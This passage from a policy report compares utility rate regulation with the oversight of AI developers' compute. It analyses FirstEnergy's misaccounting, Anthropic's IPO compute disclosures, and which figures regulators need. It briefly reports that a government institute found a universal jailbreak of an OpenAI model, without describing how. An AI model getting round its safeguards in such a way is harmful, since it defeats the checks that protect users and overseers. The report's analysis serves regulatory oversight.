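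The model uses these symbols:

- K is the firm's capital in dollars, and L is the labour it uses.
- F(K, L) is its output, and R is its revenue.
- r is the yearly cost of a dollar of capital, and w is the wage for a unit of labour.
- s is the yearly return the regulator allows on a dollar of capital, with s above r.

The firm maximises its profit, R − wL − rK. The regulator requires that the revenue left after paying for labour be no more than the allowed return, so R − wL ≤ sK. The standard method combines the two in one expression:

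R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK)

Here λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the amount by which profit would rise if the regulator let the firm earn one more dollar. At the firm's best choice, a tiny change in K or L leaves the expression unchanged. If R_K and R_L are the extra revenue from one more unit of capital and of labour, this gives two conditions:

(1 − λ)R_K = r − λs

R_L = w

A unit of output earns the same revenue whichever input produced it. R_K/R_L therefore equals F_K/F_L, where F_K and F_L are the extra output from one more unit of capital and of labour. Dividing the first condition by the second, and writing r − λs as (1 − λ)r − λ(s − r), gives:

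F_K/F_L = r/w − [λ/(1 − λ)](s − r)/w

A cost-minimising firm would choose inputs so that F_K/F_L = r/w. The last term makes the regulated firm's ratio smaller. Each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before, so a smaller ratio means the firm uses too much capital for what it produces.

For example, if r is 8 percent, s is 10 percent, λ is 0.5 and labour is measured in dollars so that w is 1, the ratio is 0.08 − 0.02, or 0.06. Suppose output is proportional to the square root of K × L, and the cheapest way to produce the firm's output takes $1 billion of capital and $80 million of labour a year. The regulated firm would instead use about $1.15 billion of capital and $69 million of labour. That is 15 percent more capital than in the cheapest mix, but it raises the firm's total yearly cost only from $160 million to about $162 million.

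*The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of lecture notes, explains that lowering s towards r makes the problem worse. In the example, λ is 0.5 if a 1 percent price rise cuts demand by 4 percent. With the same demand, lowering s to 9 percent raises λ to 0.72, and the firm then has 22 percent more capital than it needs. If s equals r exactly, the firm has no reason to prefer one mix of inputs over another. According to the notes, the effect is limited in practice because regulators can audit investments and because a utility bears the cost of waste while it waits for permission to raise its prices.

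Tests of the theory have had mixed results. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987) lists four studies from the 1970s that found utilities using too much capital, but later reviewers thought the evidence weak. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) used four decades of American rate cases to estimate that regulators had allowed shareholders between one and five percentage points more than the cost of equity, and that each extra point led utilities to own 3 to 4 percent more capital. Consumers paid about $7 billion a year more as a result. Most of that came directly from the higher returns and little from the extra equipment, much as in the example.

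No regulator sets a rate of return for AI developers, so the Averch–Johnson effect doesn't apply to them. But a rule that rewards one kind of spending over another also gives a company a reason to relabel its existing spending, and an AI developer could do that as easily as a utility.

### Captive customers and affiliated companies

A utility that competes for some customers can cut their prices and try to recover the money from customers who have no choice of supplier. In a case described by Harvard ELI, a more efficient power producer began offering contracts to small non-profit utilities that bought from Duke Energy, one of the largest American utilities. Duke responded by offering a large customer new terms worth $325 million less than their existing deal, and its internal documents contained a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to other customers. The plan became public only because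 the rival producer sued Duke under antitrust law.

State commissions are supposed to prevent this by reviewing special contracts, and some state laws require them to check that the price covers the cost of service. Harvard ELI examined 40 proceedings on contracts with data centres and found that commissions often approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. The contracts were usually confidential and few outsiders took part in the proceedings, so commissions had little evidence except the utility's own.

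Dealings between sister companies create a similar risk, because the group can put a shared cost wherever customers will pay for it. Federal rules limit this by requiring a group's central service company to charge its utilities no more than cost. FirstEnergy, an Ohio holding company with 63 subsidiaries, had such a service company for legal work, accounting and lobbying. A FERC audit completed in February 2022 found that the service company's bills did not show in enough detail what each subsidiary was paying for, so subsidiaries recorded costs in the wrong accounts (filed by the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, 2022).

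In November 2025, Ohio's utility commission found that FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities had also used customers' money to subsidise an affiliate that sold power in competitive markets (PUCO, 2025). Customers had paid the money between 2017 and 2019 through a surcharge meant for modernising the grid.

### Office work recorded as construction

The federal audit's largest finding concerned office staff pay. Investors earn a return on construction but not on operating costs. At the 8 percent return used earlier, recording $100 million of pay as construction would earn them $8 million in the first year.

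Federal rules let a utility record part of its office staff's pay as a construction cost if the staff's work has a definite relation to construction. FirstEnergy set that share with a formula instead of the time records or representative study that the rules require. In 2016, its transmission companies raised the share from 56.7 percent to 92 percent, partly by adding contractors' labour to the formula. From 2015 to 2019, the group recorded $575.5 million of office and related costs as construction costs.

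To test the formula, the auditors identified 90 departments, with 553 employees, whose work supposedly supported construction. They interviewed 80 employees chosen at random and 11 chosen by judgement. Some spent 5 percent of their time or less on construction, but FirstEnergy charged more than 90 percent of their cost to it. In its own yearly reviews, the company had found several times that the rates could be lower, but it left them unchanged because it considered the difference immaterial. FirstEnergy accepted most of the audit's findings but contested this one, and asked that any change apply only to future years.

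The audit also found that FirstEnergy's service company had recorded about $10.9 million of lobbying costs as ordinary operating costs. Federal rules put lobbying in a separate account so that regulators can keep it out of customers' prices. FirstEnergy estimated that this error overcharged transmission customers by only about $58,000. It estimated that it owed customers about $9.6 million in refunds for payments to sixteen entities linked to one person. Many of those payments lacked proper records.

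FirstEnergy was an extreme case, but PwC's *FERC Enforcement Report Brief 2025* (2025) says that federal auditors find many companies recording lobbying, charitable gifts and other costs in the wrong accounts.

### Rate cases timed to suit the utility

Utilities can also gain from the timing of rate cases. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that cases are further apart when the existing return favours the utility. This is partly why allowed returns adjust more quickly to rises in the cost of capital than to falls. If shareholders have $500 million invested and the cost of equity falls by one percentage point, a utility that keeps its old return for two more years collects an extra $10 million. The researchers discuss limiting this gain through automatic updates to the allowed return and changes to the timing of cases.

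A utility could also move costs into its test year. If $20 million of unusual repairs fell in that year, customers might pay for them every year until the next rate case. Commissions guard against this by adjusting for unusual items and comparing the test year with earlier ones. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis studied the timing of cases rather than individual repairs, so they did not measure how often utilities move costs this way.

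AI companies could gain in the same way from choosing which period to report. For instance, Anthropic's figures for how it divided its research compute cover one week in July. A regulator could require continuous records and choose the sample week afterwards.

### What the remedies achieved

Outside auditors found most of FirstEnergy's accounting errors, but the company's answers limited what they could see. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2022), the auditors repeatedly asked about lobbying in 2019 and early 2020. A senior executive swore that, to the best of his knowledge, the answers were complete. In July 2020, prosecutors unsealed charges that the speaker of Ohio's House of Representatives and his associates had taken about $60 million from the company in return for a law subsidising two nuclear plants. FirstEnergy then revised 12 of its answers,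 adding more than $90 million of lobbying and other payments it had left out. It admitted breaking FERC's duty of candor, the rule against misleading the commission or omitting important facts, and paid a penalty of $3.86 million, about 4% of the omitted amount.

Auditors may also lack the records they need. S&P Global (2022) reports that a firm hired by the Ohio commission found no document tying the grid surcharge to lobbying for the nuclear law. But the firm could not trace how the utilities had spent the money, so it could not rule out a link. The commission later faulted the utilities for this gap, because they had failed to show that they used the surcharge for its legal purpose.

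Even a clear finding may change little if the company reads it narrowly. In 2013, federal auditors told a FirstEnergy subsidiary to stop recording routine tree trimming as construction. FirstEnergy changed its policy for long-distance lines but not for local ones, arguing that the audited subsidiary owned no local lines. The 2022 audit found no reasonable basis for the distinction.

**Disallowed costs** made FirstEnergy's shareholders bear part of the loss. According to the Energy and Policy Institute's *PUCO stops FirstEnergy from making Ohio customers pay $108 million* (2025), Ohio's commission refused to let the utilities charge customers for $108 million of the office costs they had recorded as construction. A settlement in New Jersey excluded another $53 million, and Maryland's commission excluded about $12 million. These decisions came as much as ten years after the spending began.

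*Disallowances and overcapitalization in the U.S. electric utility industry* shows in theory that disallowing some of a utility's capital can increase the Averch–Johnson effect. If a firm expects to lose its return on a fixed share of all its capital, this is equivalent to lowering the allowed rate of return, s, which made the distortion worse in the example above.

Penalties for dishonesty have been larger than FERC's fine. The Ohio commission ordered $250.7 million in restitution and penalties, including three times the roughly $60 million that FirstEnergy had spent on the nuclear law. The company also paid a $230 million criminal penalty, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. The SEC separately faulted the company's books and accounting controls. Whether such penalties deter other companies depends on the odds of getting caught. A company that gained $60 million and had a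 one-in-four chance of paying three times that amount would pay only $45 million on average.

**Comparing firms** makes the regulator less dependent on any one company's figures. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed setting each firm's price at the average cost of similar firms. If three utilities have costs of 8, 9 and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the first may charge 9.5 cents, the average of the other two, and keep the difference. The third may charge only 8.5 cents and must cut its costs to avoid a loss. No firm can raise its own price by exaggerating its costs.

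This works only if the firms are similar and don't coordinate their reports. America's Medicare programme has used a related method since 1983, paying hospitals a set amount for each type of case. Hospitals could no longer gain by inflating their costs, but they could gain by changing how they classified patients. The economist Leemore Dafny found in 2005 that when Medicare raised the payment for some diagnoses, hospitals classified more patients under them.

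A regulator can offer a firm a **menu of contracts** and learn from its choice how efficient it could be. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole developed the theory in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986), for a regulator who sees only a firm's total cost. Suppose the regulator offers either a fixed $100 million for a project or full repayment of costs plus $5 million. A firm that can do the work for $90 million takes the fixed price and earns $10 million. One that needs $110 million takes repayment. The choice shows the regulator which firm is efficient, and the fixed price lets that firm keep any further savings it makes. Britain's energy regulator used a menu for electricity networks from 2005 but later replaced it. The method assumes that the regulator can trust the reported total, so it can't replace an audit.

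**Separate tracking** keeps the cost of equipment built for one customer apart from everyone else's. Harvard ELI describes a case in Virginia without it. Commission staff found that a $23 million project probably wouldn't have been needed yet without a new data centre, but existing rules would charge households about half the cost. Microsoft proposed separate tracking in Nevada in May 2026, according to Utility Dive. The utility would list the equipment each large customer needs and track it publicly from planning through operation. The customer would pay for its share, including a final charge if it left early. The utility could move an asset into general rates only with approval from Nevada's commission, which had not decided on the proposal when Utility Dive reported it.

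Ohio has already approved a stricter contract for data centres. According to Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI*, the utility AEP Ohio requires large data centres to sign for 12 years and pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity reserved for them. AEP Ohio later cut its forecast of new demand from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Critics took this as proof that the first forecast was inflated and the terms too harsh. The forecast may also have fallen because some developers withdrew speculative requests once they had to pay for them.

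### How the incentives differ for AI developers

A utility that wants higher prices gains by overstating its costs. AI developers have different reasons to misreport, and whether they gain by overstating or understating a figure depends on what it is used for.

| Situation | What the company gains by reporting | Who has a reason to check |
|---|---|---|
| Utility seeking higher prices | Higher costs, especially construction | Customers, who would pay them |
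| AI developer near a compute threshold | Less training compute | Rivals already above the threshold |
| AI developer with a safety pledge | More safety work | Its safety staff and outside researchers |
| AI developer selling shares | Lower serving costs and more research | Investors, who could sue if misled |

Investors care about the third line of a developer's costs because they often judge a business by its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Suppose a developer has revenue of $1 billion and spends $600 million on serving customers and $900 million on research. Its gross margin is 40 percent. If it relabels $150 million of serving costs as research, the margin rises to 55 percent, although it still loses $500 million. Financial auditors can limit this by requiring the company to document its rule for dividing the cost of shared chips and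 to explain any change to it.

Some of these incentives conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, the pending federal bill described earlier, the same $150 million would count toward development spending and might push the developer into a stricter tier. If a developer had to give investors and regulators the same figures, it could not understate research spending to one and overstate it to the other.

Safety work is a harder case because developers can have two incentives to overstate it. If a threshold exempts work that serves only safety, as Casper and colleagues propose, a developer can relabel ordinary training as safety work to lower its compute count and appear to keep its pledge. Auditors should examine that category most closely.

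### Which remedies work when only a few firms report

Comparing firms with one another is least reliable when there are few of them. Epoch AI tracks chip use at five leading developers, which run different businesses. Suppose each devotes 6 percent of its research compute to safety. If two start counting mixed work and report 10 percent, each honest developer is compared with an average of 8 percent among the other four. It then looks careless and has a reason to relabel its own work. England and Wales also compare water companies with one another, and their merger rules protect the number of companies left to compare. An AI regulator can't create more frontier developers, so it would do better to compare each one with its own past.

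Audits work with any number of firms, and FERC's interviews offer a model for checking a safety share. A random sample of 80 jobs would be too small, because if the true share were 6 percent, the estimate could easily be off by 5 percentage points either way. Sampling about 2,200 jobs, chosen in proportion to the compute they used, would reduce that error to about 1 point. Drawing this sample from a developer's logs would cost far less than interviewing 2,200 people. But the company could still leave jobs out of the logs, as FirstEnergy left payments out of its answers, so the auditor would also need the technical checks described earlier and records held by cloud providers and suppliers.

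A safety regulator doesn't set prices, so it can't disallow costs. But it could adopt the principle behind disallowance, that a company gets no benefit from a claim it can't document. FERC's auditors followed this principle on FirstEnergy's past office costs, recommending that the company leave out any department for which it had no evidence of time spent on construction. For AI, undocumented chip-hours could count towards the compute threshold but not towards a safety pledge.

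Menus could also work with a single developer, though the regulator would have to offer something other than money. It might let the developer choose between a simple, cautious formula and a full audit of its logs. Suppose a run took 60 million H100-hours. If the formula assumes that the chips achieved 60 percent of their rated speed, it gives a total of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, above the American threshold. If the chips really achieved 40 percent, the total was 8.6 × 10^25, and the developer has good reason to open its logs to prove it. A developer whose chips ran faster than the formula assumes would choose the formula, so the assumed speed would have to be near the top of what companies achieve.

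Separate tracking can be used on a single firm, and it suits AI developers that use different clusters for different purposes. A developer could register a cluster as serving customers and need the regulator's approval before using it for research, much as Nevada's utility would need permission to move an asset into general rates. But many developers switch chips between uses within a day, and keeping clusters separate would leave more chips idle. For shared chips, a regulator would therefore probably have to rely on job logs.

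## What a stock-market filing reveals about an AI company's compute

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus describing its business and finances. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains a prospectus, on 26 October and had amended it three times by 17 November. The company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, closing the sale on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Securities law rather than AI law required these disclosures, which makes them a good test of what a government learns when a developer has to publish its costs.

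### Spending in 2026

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A year earlier, revenue was $1.163 billion and compute and infrastructure spending was $2.334 billion. The 2 November amendment added third-quarter figures. The table uses figures from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, with the first-quarter expense calculated by subtraction.

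| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billions) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billions) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 |

Anthropic's spending on compute rose by more than three-quarters between the second and third quarters, but the amount of compute probably rose less. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, quotes the company's explanation that it bought $5.0 billion of the third quarter's compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its long-term contracts. If short-term compute cost 50 percent more per chip-hour and Anthropic had bought none in the second quarter, the amount of compute would have grown by just under half.

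### The split between research and customers

Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the first-half expense went to research and development, and that Anthropic estimated less than a third went to serving customers. That puts the expense at more than $4.5 billion for research and development and less than $3.0 billion for serving customers.

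A company whose chips do both kinds of work has to estimate such a split. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has built software that assigns jobs to four families of chips across several cloud providers. Anthropic should therefore have good records of what each chip did. To turn those records into dollar amounts, it also needs rules for how to count idle chips, free users, misuse filters and customer conversations that are later used for training.

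These rules matter more to a regulator than to an investor. Suppose serving customers accounted for 30 percent of the first-half compute expense, or $2.7 billion, and research accounted for the rest. After paying for customers' compute, the company would keep 84 percent of its revenue. If the research figure included spare chips held ready for customers, worth 10 percent of all compute, counting them as customer compute instead would lower that share to 78 percent. The service would still look very profitable to an investor, but the research compute a regulator sees for those six months would be about $900 million lower.

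### Why the reported commitments range from $518 billion to $901 billion

Anthropic has also signed contracts for future compute, and news reports have given very different totals for them.

| Total | Source of the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential draft, reported in September | Deals with six partners |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini's reading of the October filing | $417 billion of deals, plus an estimate for capacity starting in 2028–2031 |
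| About $800 billion | Other readings of the October filing | Contracts that Anthropic had not yet added up |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchases and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | The same total, updated |

The lowest figure comes from KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on the draft. It is the sum of $161.2 billion for chip leases involving Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for AMD. The leases and the Google, Amazon and Microsoft cloud deals make up the 80 percent that Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay for regardless of use. Anthropic could end most of the xAI spending with 90 days' notice.

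Anthropic's October filing left the total for its commitments blank. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) lists the figures it did give: $265.6 billion of minimum purchases and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, both as of 30 June, and about $245 billion of later agreements. These add up to about $832 billion, but the categories overlap, so the true total was uncertain. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts it at roughly $800 billion.

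Anthropic's November amendments to its IPO filing brought its total commitments to $900.9 billion, most of which is for computing and supporting infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Some of the increase since September came from larger contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's minimum spending commitments rose to $121.3 billion for Google and $44.9 billion for Microsoft.

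Some of the $900.9 billion is less firmly committed than the rest. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) explains that $213.8 billion of the earlier $895.4 billion total depended on conditions, such as suppliers finding finance, or came with rights to terminate. The remaining $682 billion or so had neither. Anthropic also expected to pay $150–175 billion under agreements with no fixed value, which it left out of the total.

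### OpenAI, xAI and outside estimates

Before the filing, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year. Spending actually grew by a factor of 4.3, from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same period of 2026. Outsiders had therefore estimated the growth of total spending well, though their estimates for individual models had large errors. The filing also gave them new information about the split between research and customers, the price of short-term compute, and the contracts for later years.

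OpenAI's figures for 2025 come mostly from press reports and its own statements. The Information reported that OpenAI had revenue of about $4.3 billion and research and development costs of $6.7 billion in the first half of that year. The research figure includes salaries as well as compute, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's compute expense. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to about 1.9 in 2025. If each H100 and its equipment uses one kilowatt, 1.9 gigawatts would power about 1.9 million H100s.

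Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which $5 billion went to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. On that estimate, serving users would be 29 percent of the total, which is consistent with Anthropic's "less than a third". But it is unclear whether the two companies' figures cover the same work.

xAI belongs to SpaceX, which prepared its own stock-market filing in 2026. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that a draft gave the cost of building its first two Colossus II computing clusters, $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX removed that figure from the public version. It kept the price of a contract to supply Anthropic with compute, $1.25 billion a month. A regulator could have used the deleted figure to estimate how much computing capacity xAI's construction budget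 would buy.

The Anthropic contract is also useful because both the buyer and the seller have had to describe their dealings to investors. If their accounts of the contract differed, a regulator would know what to ask about. Forlini reports that Anthropic's later agreements with SpaceX brought the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029.

### What a safety regulator could work out

At $2 an hour, the $8.945 billion expense would buy about 4.5 billion H100-hours, enough to run a million H100s continuously for six months. At $2.74, the October market price, it would be enough for about 750,000 H100s over the same period. This range is only approximate because Anthropic uses several kinds of chip and the expense includes other infrastructure.

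A regulator could also see that Anthropic spends far more on compute than on staff. The company spent $1.7 billion on personnel in the third quarter, according to Dina, less than a fifth of what it spent on compute.

The contracts indicate future spending, which training totals for finished models cannot. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. Its third-quarter expense would come to $39 billion over a full year. The payments it expects between then and the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. Contract payments and yearly expenses follow different accounting rules, but the planned expansion is clearly very large.

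Anthropic usually arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub, so officials could learn of an expansion before the chips were running. The filing also names suppliers, so an auditor would know whose records to compare with Anthropic's logs. One of these suppliers is Fluidstack, which helps develop and operate data centres for Anthropic.

### What investors do not need to know

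American securities law requires companies to disclose material facts. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court defined a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The commitments easily meet this test because they could bankrupt the company if demand fell. Radar Digital also reports that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model, which matters to investors because it postpones revenue from the model.

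Some information useful for safety passes the same test. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue over nine months, or $1.7–2.3 billion. Anthropic has a financial reason to tell investors, since it would lose those sales by enforcing its rules. The estimate doesn't separate customers trying to build a weapon from those reselling access without permission, although a safety regulator would treat the two very differently.

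The compute used for each model is less important to shareholders. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million at the October market price. Spending on research compute in the first half would have covered at least 23 such runs, or one such run and several thousand smaller experiments. The cost to shareholders would have been the same, but the legal duties and possible dangers could differ greatly.

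A regulator can learn more by combining the filing with McCandlish's statement that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Ten models just below that limit would together have cost less than $1.9 billion, well under half of the spending on research compute in the first six months alone. Much of the rest presumably went to experiments, unreleased models and internal use, unless one of the models above the limit used an enormous amount of compute.

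Safety work is also hard to find in the accounts. If the 6 percent share that Anthropic voluntarily reported for one week in July applied to the whole half-year, safety research would have used at least $270 million of compute. Doubling that amount would have raised total compute spending by about 3 percent, a change that few investors would notice but that could matter a great deal to the safety of the next model.

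Internal use of AI is harder to dismiss as unimportant to investors. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve its own successors, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails. But splitting compute only between research and customers does not show how much of it Claude uses to do research. If internal inference rose from 10 to 30 percent of all compute while other experiments shrank by the same amount, the research total would not change.

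### What legal liability adds

Anthropic has strong reasons to get these figures right. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. Someone who wilfully includes a false statement can go to prison for up to five years.

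Damages for a false compute figure in a stock-market filing could be far larger than the fines in AI safety laws. Investors paid about $93.5 billion in Anthropic's offering. If a false figure caused the shares to fall 10 percent below the offer price, the buyers could claim up to $9.4 billion. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

But liability doesn't make every number equally reliable. The auditors examined the accounts for 2023 to 2025, but the figures for the first half of 2026 are unaudited, as Global Data Center Hub notes. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

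Investors have less legal protection when a disclosed figure is an estimate than when it is a fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, though a company can still be liable if it misleads investors about the basis for the opinion. Anthropic's total compute bill is a fact that its suppliers' invoices can confirm, but the share attributed to serving customers is partly a judgement, so an investor would find that figure harder to challenge in court.

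Dean and Larsen's idea of reporting compute allocation in financial disclosures would work best for figures that affect the share price. If a company overstated its safety compute by $100 million, shareholders might have no loss to sue over. A safety regulator would need its own penalty for false figures, including those that investors don't care about.

### The AUDIT AI Act

Four senators introduced a bill on 19 November 2026 that would require public companies to say more about how they pay for AI. Its full name is the Advancing Uniform Disclosure of Investments and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence Act. The sponsors are two Democrats, Mark Warner and Angela Alsobrooks, and two Republicans, John Kennedy and Mike Rounds. Faisal (2026), in *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals*, describes three sets of disclosures:

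- Companies outside the financial industry would identify the joint ventures, special-purpose companies and other major debt arrangements behind their AI spending.
- Companies would say whether they have an AI governance policy and a board committee devoted to AI, and explain why if they don't. They would have to publish any policy they have.
- Companies with significant AI exposure would add a standard section on risks, including dependence on a few compute providers and changes in the cost of training and inference.

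The SEC would have 180 days to write the rules. It would also study how companies account for AI research, revenue and capital spending.

The first requirement targets arrangements like one Dina describes, in which several banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a new company that buys Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom will absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults. Investors want to know who bears the risk. The same disclosure would help a safety regulator establish who owns the chips and who uses them, which is part of the inventory an auditor needs.

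The section on risks might encourage companies to discuss training and inference costs separately, but the requirements Faisal describes would not make them disclose FLOP totals, safety spending or the compute used for internal inference. A developer could also avoid the Act by staying private. The accounting study may be more useful to safety officials than the disclosures. If it led to a common definition of AI research spending, officials could compare Anthropic's split with another listed developer's and would have a starting point for the more detailed accounts proposed earlier.

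## Which figures would change a regulator's decision, and who should see them

A regulator could ask AI companies for far more figures than its staff could read. One way to choose among them is to name, for each figure, a decision that officials would make differently depending on its value, then work out how accurate the figure must be and how soon they need it. If nobody can name such a decision, the figure may still interest researchers or investors, but it is of little use to a safety regulator.

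Suppose an agency can test a model for $2 million, and catching a dangerous one would prevent $1 billion of harm. Testing is worth the money if the chance of danger is above 0.2 percent. For a leading developer's next model, the agency might put that chance at 3 percent, and no plausible compute total would bring it below 1 percent, so the agency would test the model whatever the company reported. For an unknown start-up's model, the estimate might be 0.05 percent, which is too low to justify a test. If the agency then learned that the start-up planned a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate might rise to 1 percent, and the agency would test the model.

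The table applies the same reasoning to ten figures. The accuracy and timing are rough judgements.

| Figure | Decision it could change | Accuracy needed | When officials need it | Value to a safety regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a planned large run | Whether to test a model before the company uses it internally | Within a factor of 2 or 3 | Before training starts | High |
| Total training compute | When to revise a threshold | Within 30 percent near the threshold | Yearly, or at release if the model is near it | High |
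| Post-training compute | Whether to test a model again | Within 50 percent | Before the new version goes into use | Medium |
| Internal inference | Where to send inspectors | Within 25 percent | Monthly | High |
| Share of research done by AI | Whether a company has reached a limit in its own safety policy | A few percentage points | Monthly | High, if anyone can measure it well |
| Monitoring compute | Whether to inspect a company's oversight of its AI agents | Within 50 percent | Monthly | Medium |
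| Safety share of research compute | Whether a company is keeping a spending pledge | One or two percentage points | During the pledge | Low without a pledge |
| New capacity on order | How many inspectors to hire | Within 50 percent | A year ahead | Medium |
| Cost of serving a token | How well a company must protect a model from theft | Within a factor of 2 | At release, and after large efficiency gains | Medium |
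| Total spending | Which companies a law covers | Within 10 percent near a legal limit | Yearly | Low for inspections |

### Decisions about a single model

Notice of a planned run is useful mainly because it comes early. At the chip speed assumed throughout this report, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about eight weeks on 50,000 H100s. If the agency hears of the run on the first day, its testers have eight weeks to arrange access and prepare. A twofold error in the planned FLOP would hardly matter to them, but a month's delay would take away about half of that time.

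Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak", a way around OpenAI's safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on the company's claim.

Notices also cover only the runs a company reports. Lifland points out that a rule requiring approval before training works only if auditors can account for all of a company's chips.

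Officials can wait longer for training totals when revising a threshold. Suppose four new models exceed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and five more fall between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26. If tests find that all nine have similar abilities, officials have a good reason to halve the threshold. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, so they could not place the five models in that narrow range. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that lawmakers first state what they want a threshold to achieve and be ready to replace the metric as well as the number.

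An agency could use post-training compute to tell when its test results are out of date. Suppose testers examine an early version of the example model after 10^24 FLOP of post-training, and the developer then adds another 3.8 × 10^24. The model has now had almost five times as much post-training compute as the version they tested. The compute figure can't show what the model has learned, but an agency could reasonably require a new test whenever post-training compute doubles.

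The compute needed to serve a token limits how many copies of a model someone can run. The example model needs 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If an H100 does 2 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second while serving, it produces 500 tokens a second. A company with 100,000 H100s could run about a million copies at 50 tokens a second each. Someone who stole the model's weights and had $1 million a month to spend on chips at $2.74 per chip-hour could run about 5,000. If a new technique cut the compute per token tenfold, the thief could run 50,000, and the agency might demand stronger protection for the weights. These are upper limits, because agents also use compute for reading. The agency would need to see tokens per chip-hour rather than the price per token, which a company may set below cost.

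Testers need the same figure to decide how many attempts to allow a model. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #172*, recommends that companies consider inference compute when judging whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, and estimate its abilities at several inference budgets.

### How much of the research AI does

Internal inference figures could help an agency choose which company to inspect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing internal with external inference, because both grow when a company expands but only internal inference grows when AI takes over more of its research. Suppose a company's total compute grows by 20 percent in a quarter while the share going to internal inference rises from 5 to 15 percent. Internal inference has then grown 3.6-fold. Even if each quarter's figure is off by up to 25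 percent, internal inference has at least doubled, and an inspector should ask why.

IFP proposes a stronger response, in which officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources from that research to serving customers or to making automated research safer. Officials would need recent figures on internal use to apply such a rule.

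The share of research done by AI is harder to interpret. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI does the tasks it can handle 100 times as fast as people do. If AI can handle 90 percent of the work, the project takes 10.9 days, including 10 days of human work. At 99 percent, it takes about two days. AI's share has risen by only nine percentage points, but the research is more than five times as fast. Chan and colleagues warn of this effect. They also warn that many of their measures record automation only after it has happened.

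Staff surveys are a poor way to measure the share. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a survey of employees' AI use provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

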